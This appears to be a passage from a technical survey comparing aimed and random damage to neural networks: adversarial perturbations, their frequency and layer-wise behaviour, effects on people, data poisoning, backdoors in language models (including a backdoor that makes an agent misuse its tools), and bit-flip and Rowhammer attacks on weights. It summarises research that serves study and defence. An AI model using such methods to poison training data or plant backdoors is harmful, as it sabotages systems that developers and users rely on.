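The accounts make different predictions about when perturbations transfer and what makes a network more robust:

| Account | A perturbation transfers when | A network becomes more robust when |
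|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Both networks have learned the same fragile patterns | It ignores those patterns, at some cost in accuracy |
| Adversarial bugs | It rarely does | Its output changes less sharply between nearby inputs |
| Superposition | Both networks arrange their features alike | It stores fewer features or arranges them better |
| Perceptual manifolds | No specific prediction | Each class fills fewer dimensions |

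The two explanations also differ on how much vulnerability depends on the data. Non-robust features cannot be the only cause, because networks can be vulnerable even when the data contains no fragile patterns, as with Nakkiran's black and white images and the compressed tasks of Stevinson and colleagues. Superposition cannot be the only cause either, because a network with enough room for every feature can still be vulnerable. The two-value example with cats and dogs needs no compression, and linear classifiers can have boundaries that tilt towards the data without storing anything in superposition.

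These accounts could all be partly correct. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features. A new network could learn from these combinations if it arranged its own features similarly, and Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data encourage similar arrangements. If many such combinations can activate a class, the network would also assign a wide range of inputs to it, giving the class a high-dimensional perceptual manifold.

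*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested a direct link between non-robust features and superposition. It used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, which reduced its superposition. With ordinary training, the network kept all 100 features in two of the four settings.

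The result follows partly from the experiment's design. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average length of an input, which is several times the largest value a weak feature could have. The attacker could therefore easily erase any information in those features, so storing them did little to improve the network's performance. Features of natural images don't divide so cleanly into weak and strong, and no one has yet shown that adversarial training reduces superposition in large networks in the same way.

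## How the two kinds of perturbation differ in frequency, inside the network and to human eyes

An adversarial perturbation often looks like random noise to a person, even when it contains features that a network can learn from. Researchers have compared adversarial and random perturbations by splitting them into frequency components, following them through a network's layers and showing them to people.

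### Splitting a perturbation into waves

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, which are patterns of light and dark bands at a regular spacing. Wide bands are low frequencies and narrow bands are high ones. A row of four pixels needs only four waves, each scaled here to an l2 size of 1:

- (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is the lowest frequency, with no variation at all.
- (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0, −0.71) both complete one cycle across the row.
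- (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) is the highest frequency and switches at every pixel.

The amount of a wave in a perturbation is found by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the results. For the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), the amount is 0.2 for the last wave and zero for the others. A wave's energy is the square of its amount, so the last wave's energy is 0.04. The energies of all the waves add up to the squared l2 size of the perturbation.

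If the four signs are random instead, each wave has an average energy of 0.01. Noise that is independent and equally strong in every pixel always spreads its energy evenly in this way, and engineers call it white noise. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. White noise therefore has a much larger share of its energy at high frequencies than a photograph does.

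### The frequencies that harm a network

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, mapped how sensitive networks are to each frequency. They added one wave at a time to the test images, keeping its l2 size fixed, and recorded the error rate. On CIFAR-10, with waves of size 4, an ordinarily trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on Gaussian noise or adversarial examples were far more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise had size 8 and was confined to the very lowest frequencies.

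This helps explain why both kinds of training reduced accuracy on images with altered contrast in Ford and colleagues' experiments, since changes in contrast mostly affect low frequencies. Fog also mostly affects low frequencies, but frequency is a poor predictor of how training affects accuracy in fog. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent.

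On average, successful PGD perturbations against an adversarially trained network had most of their energy at low frequencies, as photographs do, while those against an ordinary network had energy spread about equally across all frequencies, as white noise does.

An average spectrum doesn't always distinguish an attack from noise. In a linear classifier, the effects of the waves that make up a perturbation add up or cancel, just as the effects of its pixels do. An attacker can match the energy of white noise at every frequency but choose the signs so that every wave lowers the score.

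In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly a network's output responded to each frequency in a PGD perturbation. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks responded most to higher frequencies, and adversarial training shifted the response to lower ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of it, the response was already strongest at low and middle frequencies before adversarial training. The researchers argue that experiments on CIFAR-10 were largely responsible for the assumption, shared by many in the field, that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency. That assumption led some to propose removing perturbations with blurring or JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. These defences leave the network sensitive at lower frequencies, where an attacker can still search for perturbations.

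They then confined attacks to one frequency at a time. At each PGD step, they split the gradient into frequencies, set all but one to zero and converted the result back into pixels. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks did the most damage to ordinary networks, and low-frequency attacks did the most to adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training did not cause this reversal on the other two datasets.

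The datasets probably differ because their useful information lies at different frequencies. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images with 90 per cent of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum removed. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on TinyImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet. ImageNet networks seem to rely much more on low frequencies than the others do, and an attacker gains most by altering information that a network uses. This explanation would fit the theory of non-robust features.

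*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) found less variation. Across three datasets and four network designs, adversarial images differed most from the originals in the upper part of the low-frequency range. However, the paper's band-by-band comparison also depends on how much of the original image lies in each band, so the result doesn't directly contradict the finding that attacks vary with the dataset.

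### Structured patterns that ignore the gradient

Some regular patterns can be made without any gradient from the target model. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, explain why even a single wave might be harmful. Suppose a convolutional filter subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour, and the row wraps round at the end. The filter turns (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) into (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2), which is the same wave at twice the strength, but it removes a uniform brightening entirely.

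Tsuzuku and Sato prove that a stack of convolutional layers without nonlinear functions is most sensitive to a single frequency. Because real networks are nonlinear, the researchers also ran experiments. Most convolutional networks were very sensitive to some frequencies, while most networks without convolutional layers were not.

For ImageNet, they tried many frequencies on sample images and chose the one that changed the most labels on average across four networks. The table shows the share of labels that a wave at that frequency changed, with an l-infinity budget of 10/255.

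| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Single wave | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Optimised universal perturbation | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |

The wave probably had a slightly larger l2 size than the noise, but this explains little of the gap, because noise with twice the budget should have had a larger l2 size than the wave and still changed only 14.9 to 19.7 per cent of labels. The table also understates how effective optimised perturbations can be, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed these universal perturbations for other networks, on which they worked much better.

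Tsuzuku and Sato queried the networks to choose the single wave's frequency, so their choice used some information about the networks. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, instead drew patterns at random, using two methods from computer graphics. Perlin noise starts with random slopes at the points of a grid and blends smoothly between them. Co and colleagues then applied a sine function, which turns the result into distinct bands. Gabor noise scatters many copies of a small striped patch across the image.

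The experiment used 1,000 patterns of each type and 10,000 random-sign perturbations, with each change limited to 16 of 255 brightness levels. The table shows Inception-v3's error rates on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Its error rate on the unaltered photographs was 22.3 per cent.

| Type of noise | Least harmful pattern | Median | Most harmful pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
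| Gabor | 24.7% | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin | 26.4% | 57.7% | 73.2% |

Random signs change every value by the full 16 levels, so before clipping, no perturbation within the budget has a larger l2 norm. The additional errors from Gabor and Perlin noise must therefore come from their structure.

Both types still count as random noise because they use no knowledge of the particular model. Random noise can be very harmful if its distribution favours patterns that convolutional networks in general are sensitive to. One Perlin pattern produced an error rate of 86.7 per cent on VGG-19 and 45.9 per cent on a network trained on adversarial examples from several models. But Co and colleagues used some knowledge of networks to choose the distribution, because they picked textures that resembled known universal perturbations.

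Perturbations designed for a particular image are still far more effective. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled an ImageNet classifier on every image with perturbations whose average l-infinity size was less than a tenth that of the Perlin noise. A typical Perlin noise pattern left 42 per cent of images correctly classified.

### Growth from layer to layer

A perturbation has to change a network's internal values before it can change the output. In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) measured how far FGSM perturbations and random noise of the same size moved these values from those for the clean image. They did this at every unit of ResNet-110, a CIFAR-10 network with three stages of 18 units each.

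Both kinds of perturbation mostly grew during the first two stages, though the adversarial ones grew faster. In the third stage the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply near the end.

A layer can do both because it amplifies some directions and shrinks others. Suppose it has 100 perpendicular directions, multiplies movement along one of them by 5 and halves movement along the rest. A random perturbation of length 1 typically moves 0.1 along each direction, so its new length is

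√(0.1² × 5² + 99 × 0.1² × 0.5²) = 0.7

Rothauge and colleagues found that the last units of ResNet-110 amplified fewer directions than earlier units did, but that adversarial perturbations, unlike random ones, lined up much more closely with the most amplified direction in those last units.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found similar growth in Inception-v3. They trained a network to remove adversarial perturbations from the pixels. On images whose pixels had been changed by up to 16 brightness levels, it reduced the average difference from the clean image by more than 60 per cent, but accuracy stayed at about 14 per cent. The remaining perturbation grew through the layers until its effect was close to that of the full attack and much larger than that of Gaussian noise.

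Another denoiser, trained to restore the classifier's logits instead of the pixels, raised accuracy to 69.2 per cent, even though the denoised images differed more from the clean ones than the adversarial images had. The attacks weren't designed to get past the denoiser, so this isn't a measure of robust accuracy. Still, the larger change to the pixels did less harm here because its direction was different.

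Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give figures for this growth across 12 combinations of dataset and network. For each pair of successive layers, they calculated

(squared change in the later layer / its number of values) / (squared change in the earlier layer / its number of values)

The limit for each ratio was based on harmless alterations (cropping, flipping and random noise). At least one ratio exceeded its limit for 87.5 per cent of attacked images, compared with 3.6 per cent of harmlessly altered ones. The 3.6 per cent figure is low partly because the limits were based on harmless alterations, and it combines all three kinds, so it does not show the rate for noise alone. For attacked images, the largest ratio made up 70 per cent of the total on average, so the growth was concentrated in one step.

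An attacker can suppress these signs. Yun and colleagues built a detector based on inconsistencies between layers and set it to flag 5 per cent of clean images. When the attack was also designed to lower the detector's score, it caused undetected errors on 77 to 79 per cent of the images that the network had originally classified correctly.

Studies differ on whether the effect of an adversarial perturbation grows steadily through the network. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) reports that the average size of the change in internal values stayed small throughout the convolutional layers and rose sharply only in the final, fully connected layer. The direction of those values drifted earlier, gradually in some networks. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) found that sensitivity to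 attacks rose from layer to layer, whereas Gaussian noise mainly disturbed the early layers. Both studies found that adversarial perturbations have a large effect near the output, but how that effect builds up across the layers depends on the network and on how researchers measure the change.

### Effects on people

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested whether perturbations made for networks also affect people who have little time to look. When the correct class was not an answer option, the perturbations biased people's choices towards the attack's target class. When the correct class was an option, most participants were less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones.

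Any noise might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers included a control in which they flipped each perturbation vertically before adding it to the image. Flipping preserves the perturbation's size in every norm and its mix of coarse and fine detail, but stops it from lining up with the picture. This is a better control than white noise, which would also change the mix of detail. The researchers concluded that the direction of the perturbation, in combination with the particular image, matters to human vision.

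Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that adversarial changes influence people, though an observer might dismiss the changes as a harmless imaging artefact. "Imperceptible" can mean that people see no change, that they see one but think nothing of it, or that it has no effect on their answers. These results are evidence against assuming that a change has no effect on people's answers just because it looks harmless. They don't show that people fail as networks do, since a bias in people's choices is a much weaker effect than a confident error on almost every image.

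People may still notice a perturbation with a small norm. Co and colleagues note that low-frequency patterns tend to be more visible than high-frequency ones of the same size. Visibility also depends on the image. Maiya and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations could be imperceptible on larger datasets, contrary to an earlier claim that they visibly change the picture.

In another set of experiments, people could work out which wrong label a machine had given an image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) first used handwritten digits in which the attack had changed up to 14 per cent of the pixels. A later experiment used photographs with an adversarial patch near the border, which could cover as little as 2 per cent of the pixels. There, 87 per cent of participants identified the machine's answers more often than chance, and people agreed with the machine more often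 than chance on every image.

The 87 per cent is a share of participants, not of correct answers, so it could include people who did only slightly better than guessing. The patches were also visible, and people may have used them as clues. Guessing what a machine would answer is different from seeing the wrong object, so this experiment provides little evidence about imperceptible perturbations.

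### Network models of the visual cortex

Neuroscientists use image networks to predict brain activity by fitting a linear formula that converts the values in one layer into the responses recorded by a brain scanner. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) attacked such models of three areas of the visual cortex, which respond mainly to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. They used 14 ordinary networks, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, and existing scans of four people.

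The ordinary models predicted brain responses about equally well, but a perturbation with an l2 size of 5 could change their predictions drastically. A pilot experiment suggested that people could not detect perturbations of this size. In one example, a perturbation to a photograph of a face moved the predicted response of the face area far outside its expected range. A shuffled version of the perturbation, with the same size and statistics, had little or no effect.

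Perturbations made for one ordinary model had little effect on the others. The directions to which two models were most sensitive were almost at right angles (cosine similarity near zero). Models can therefore predict the same brain data equally well while depending on different details of the image, so a perturbation that disrupts one model is weak evidence of how a brain would respond. The transfer test was strict because it used a single gradient step and a small perturbation budget.

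Adversarially trained models were much more stable, and their perturbations transferred better, especially to one another. McNeal and Ratan Murty then raised the limit on perturbation size until the perturbations for each model had about the same effect on its predictions. The adversarially trained models needed much larger perturbations, which visibly changed what the pictures showed. Perturbations aimed at the face area made images look either more or less like faces, and those meant to increase the scene area's response turned people into background. These larger perturbations also transferred reliably to other models, and random noise of the same size could not fully account for the effect.

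These perturbations are visible, so their success doesn't suggest that the brain has the hidden weaknesses of ordinary networks. McNeal and Ratan Murty propose using the altered images as stimuli in future brain experiments to test whether the real visual areas respond as the models predict.

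## Aimed and random damage to training data and model weights

An attacker can also change a model's training data or its weights. Both can be damaged by accident, such as when annotators mislabel images, web pages contain garbled text or a bit flips in a memory chip. These accidents provide a random baseline to compare with the attacks.

### Random errors in labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on data in which random labels far outnumbered correct ones. They used each MNIST training image 101 times, once with its correct label and 100 times with random labels. A convolutional network trained this way classified 91 per cent of test images correctly. A larger network reached 85 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels for each correct one.

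Of the 101 labels for a picture of a 3, about 11 are "3", and each other digit appears about 10 times. The random labels pull the network towards all ten digits about equally, so their effects on the weights mostly cancel, while the effects of the correct labels add up. A network that matched these proportions exactly would give "3" a probability of 10.9 per cent and each other digit 9.9 per cent, so its answer would still be "3".

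The errors cancel only if there are enough examples. With 10 random labels for each correct one, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, and with 50 they needed 10,000. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that certain networks can approach the best possible accuracy, given unlimited data, if wrong labels are spread evenly over K classes. The chance of a wrong label must be below (K − 1)/K. For ten classes that limit is 90 per cent, the point at which the correct label is no more common than any other.

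Wrong labels do more harm when they are consistent with one another than when they are random. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small language model to choose among fixed options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Replacing 20 per cent of the labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. When each wrong label was instead the option most easily confused with the correct one, the same share of errors lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers used the test items to find the confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap. Rolnick and colleagues had found little difference between errors spread evenly across the wrong labels and errors spread unevenly until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one, but they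 had far more examples.

### Random errors in text and rewards

Language models tolerate a lot of random text in their training data. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained GPT-2-sized models on web text mixed with random tokens, the word fragments that such models process. When 20 per cent of the data was random, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1 per cent. The models learned very little about the random text because it has no pattern to learn.

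A small share of bad data may also do little harm because training ends near a minimum of the loss. If the bad data shifts the weights in proportion to its share ε, the loss on clean data rises in proportion to ε², so a tenth as much bad data does a hundredth as much damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan prove this for smooth losses in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026). But the damage to their language models followed a power law with a non-integer exponent, so the square rule is at best a rough guide.

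In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when the program that checks the answers makes random mistakes. In their model, the outcome depends on

J = share of correct answers rewarded − share of wrong answers rewarded

If the checker rewards 70 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, J, the difference between these rates, is 0.3, and the model learns more slowly but ends up equally accurate. If J is negative, the model gets worse. Experiments on programming tasks also showed a switch from improvement to decline when J fell below 0.

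Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong answers in the training data did much more harm in mathematics. Earlier research had reported good results from training on answers that were all supposedly wrong, but at least 16 per cent of them were correct. When all the answers really were wrong, accuracy was 8 to 10 per cent lower than after training on correct answers. When half were wrong, it was still more than 3 per cent lower on one benchmark.

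The two studies used different kinds of error. Rad and colleagues' checker makes mistakes at random each time, so they can cancel out. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers came from a language model and stay the same whenever the question comes up, so training repeatedly rewards the same mistake.

### Small changes to every training image

One form of availability poisoning adds a small perturbation to each training image and leaves its label correct. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) compared several such attacks on CIFAR-10 with random noise:

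| Perturbation added to the training images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| DeepConfuse, an earlier attack | 31.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.85% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 6.25% |

The adversarial perturbations come from running PGD on another network. Suppose the attack adds invisible deer features to a picture of a cat, which keeps the label "cat". A network trained on many such pictures can learn that deer features mean "cat". The attack uses the effect shown in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues to sabotage someone else's training. The accuracy of 6.25 per cent is below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, which fits the idea that the network has learned wrong associations.

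To make error-minimising noise, the attacker instead looks for the perturbation that makes the loss on a training image as low as possible, so the perturbation becomes an easy clue to the label. The network learns this clue and little about what the object looks like, so it does badly on clean test images, which lack the clue.

Even random noise can act as such a clue. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), which introduced error-minimising noise, found that networks withstood random noise drawn separately for each image but were very vulnerable when every image in a class received the same random pattern. Stopping training early avoided much of this harm. Without that precaution, accuracy can fall to about the level of guessing, and *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports 10.46 per cent for this kind of noise.

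*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) found that the perturbations from advanced attacks are linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of their pixel values can tell the classes apart. Artificial patterns with this property were enough for a successful attack. The attacker therefore needs a pattern that is easy to learn and correlates with the label, but does not need any particular model's gradient.

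*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes a more recent attack. Altering every CIFAR-10 training image reduced test accuracy from 95.12 to 28.12 per cent. Accuracy fell for every network design the researchers tested, and when the training set included some unaltered images.

### Errors on one chosen input

Targeted poisoning can cause an error on one chosen input even when the attack is clean-label, meaning that every poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a person.

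*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attack meant to make a network label a particular photograph of an aeroplane "frog". The attacker alters photographs of frogs so that their values in a late layer of the network are close to those of the aeroplane. A network trained to label these photographs "frog" may then give the aeroplane the same label, without the attacker having to alter the aeroplane photograph. When all the network's layers were trained, the attack used photographs of 50 different frogs, each with a faint image of the aeroplane laid over it. The frogs were different because training on many altered copies of one frog works like adversarial training and makes the network robust to the alteration.

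In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping (2020) used gradients to choose the alterations. The attacker calculates how the weights would have to change for the network to misclassify the target, then makes small changes to some training images so that the gradient from those images, with their correct labels, moves the weights in that direction. Each image has a slight effect, but the effects add up over training, much as the effects of single pixels add up in FGSM. This was the first poisoning attack to cause a targeted error in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset.

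### Why a repeated trigger is learned

In *BadNets* (2017), the attacker paired triggers, such as a yellow square on a traffic sign, with a chosen output. The poisoned networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on clean images, so a normal test would not have revealed the attack. Some units in the last convolutional layer responded only to the trigger.

A linear classifier shows why so few examples can be enough. Suppose the trigger is one pixel that is white (1) in 250 poisoned images and black (0) in all the clean ones. In a training step, each image changes a pixel's weight in proportion to that pixel's value, so the clean images don't change the trigger pixel's weight and each poisoned image pushes it towards the attacker's class. If each push has size 1, the total is 250. If the 250 images had random labels from two classes, the pushes would partly cancel and the total would typically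 be about √250, or 16. If each poisoned image had a different trigger pixel, each of those pixels' weights would get only one push.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a slightly richer model exactly. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of the examples in one class and changes their labels. In a linear model, the poisoned examples shift the weights by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to a test input multiplies that shift by α, so the effect depends on πα². If the model can also learn a feature that responds to the square of the trigger, the effect depends on πα⁴. Cutting the number of poisoned examples to a hundredth then requires a trigger about 3 times as strong for the same effect, compared with 10 times for the linear model. In both cases, the share π has no first-order effect on clean accuracy.

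In tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that learned features could likewise be backdoored with weaker triggers than networks whose features stayed fixed. The ability to learn new features, which makes networks useful, therefore also makes them easier to backdoor.

### A few hundred documents

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. By that measure, larger language models looked safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training data.

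Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They repeated each set-up with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, which made 72 models in total. A poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

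The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one.

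Ru and colleagues also trained their models on random tokens, in a share more than 100,000 times larger, and the models hardly changed. The main difference is that Souly and colleagues always put the same phrase before the gibberish. Ru and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary text, and Souly and colleagues on text after the trigger, but the contrast fits the calculation with the trigger pixel. Clean documents don't contain the phrase, so adding more of them does little to weaken what the model has learned about it.

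Seddik and Seddik's model explains only part of this result. In their model, the trigger strength an attack needs depends on the share of poisoned data, so if the data grows 20-fold while the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the trigger has to be about twice as strong. Souly and colleagues found no need for a stronger trigger. They suggest that the model being trained has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples, because the attack was less efficient when each step included more of them.

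The number of poisoned examples mattered in the same way when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned two chat models. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the conclusion to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The largest model was small by current standards, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

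### Follow-up studies in 2026

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training. It poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, then put the models through clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, the backdoor survived in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for a clean model. But 0.1 per cent is hundreds of times the share of poisoned data in Souly and colleagues' largest model, so it remains unclear whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive.

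*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model with a more complex backdoor, which makes an AI agent misuse its tools. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. This threshold is much higher than 250, which suggests that the number needed depends on the behaviour and the training method.

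The success of a poisoning attack also depends on which training examples are poisoned. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) varied only this choice, keeping the model, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples the same, and the success rate ranged from 3 to 80 per cent. A defender who tests only randomly chosen sets may therefore badly underestimate the worst case, just as a tester who adds only random noise to inputs does.

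### Choosing which bits to flip

A finished model can fail if its stored weights change. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, looked for the smallest number of flipped bits that would ruin an image classifier. Many devices store each weight as an 8-bit whole number,

−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + 2b₁ + b₀

where each b is 0 or 1, and multiply it by a scale that a whole layer shares.

Suppose a stored weight is 5, or 00000101, and the loss rises by 0.01 for each unit added to it. Flipping the first bit changes the weight to −123, which should lower the loss by 1.28. Flipping the last changes it to 4 and makes almost no difference. Flipping the second changes it to 69, which should raise the loss by 0.64, so an attacker would choose that bit.

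Rakin and colleagues' search repeats three steps:

1. In each layer, rank the bits by gradient and try flipping the top one in the direction that should raise the loss.
2. Measure the actual loss on a small sample of images, then restore the bit.
3. Flip the bit from the layer where the loss rose most, and leave it flipped.

The second step checks the gradient's estimate, as HotFlip does for changed characters. The table shows the median number of flips that reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 0.2 per cent. Random guessing gives 0.1 per cent.

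| Network | Accuracy before the attack | Bits in the weights | Chosen flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.1% | 489 million | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 94 million | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.1% | 174 million | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 204 million | 11 |

In contrast, 100 random flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than one percentage point. About 12 of those would have hit the first bit of a weight, where a flip causes the largest change, so large changes ruin the network only if they are in the right weights and in the right direction.

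In VGG-16, early layers were more vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, 20 chosen bit flips in its first layer reduced accuracy to 10 per cent, while 20 in its last layer left it at 85 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that the disturbance grows as it passes through later layers, though in ResNets the chosen bits were spread more evenly. Training a network with flipped bits, by analogy with adversarial training, did not protect it, because the search always found others among its 93 million bits.

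### When one random flip is enough

The contrast depends on how the computer stores the weights. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the digits. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) notes that flips in these three parts have very different effects. If a weight is 0.02, flipping the lowest digit bit barely changes it, while flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 6.8 × 10³⁶, which is large enough to overwhelm everything else in the calculation.

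Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to make ResNet-18 useless. Each 32-bit weight has one such bit, so 100 random flips would hit at least one with a probability of about 96 per cent. An attacker therefore gains little from searching carefully for bits to flip. Storing weights as 8-bit numbers limits how far one flip can move a weight, so Rakin and colleagues needed a search to attack those networks.

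Large language models have sensitive bits too. *TFL* (2026) cites a result in which flipping one chosen bit severely damaged models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of 3 in 10,000. Its perplexity stayed near normal in most of the 500 trials but rose above 100 in 26 of them, reaching 6,442 in the worst. The researchers traced some of these failures to single bits, the kind an attacker would look for.

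Such flips can happen in real hardware through Rowhammer, an effect in which repeated access to one row of memory disturbs the bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate it on NVIDIA graphics processors' memory, where the flips lowered the accuracy of models by up to 80 per cent. According to *GPUThor* (2026), the first such attacks produced only tens of flips in each memory bank, and error correction was enough to stop them. *GPUThor* presents a stronger attack aimed at processors with error correction switched on. An attacker who can flip only certain bits has far fewer to choose from than Rakin and colleagues' search assumes, so many real attacks would probably need more than the 11 to 17 flips they counted.

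### Aiming without a finished model

Aimed changes to inputs, datasets or weights do more harm than random ones in two ways. Some attacks make many small changes whose effects add up, as FGSM does with pixels and gradient matching does with training images. Others make a few changes where each has a large effect, as the bit search does with weights and sparse attacks do with the most influential pixels. Random changes can do nearly as much harm when sensitive places are common, as with floating-point exponents, or when their distribution makes patterns that exploit a weakness likely, as with the stripes that fool convolutional networks.

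Poisoning differs from attacks on inputs because the attacker acts before the model's weights exist. The attacker may use another model's gradient, but can also rely on training to find and strengthen a pattern. A pattern drawn at random, with no knowledge of any model, can therefore be a powerful poison if every image of a class carries it. The effect of changes to training data depends mostly on whether they agree with one another and with the label. Because poisoning works through learning, a defender can prevent the weakness from forming by removing the poisoned examples before training, an option that attacks on inputs do not allow.
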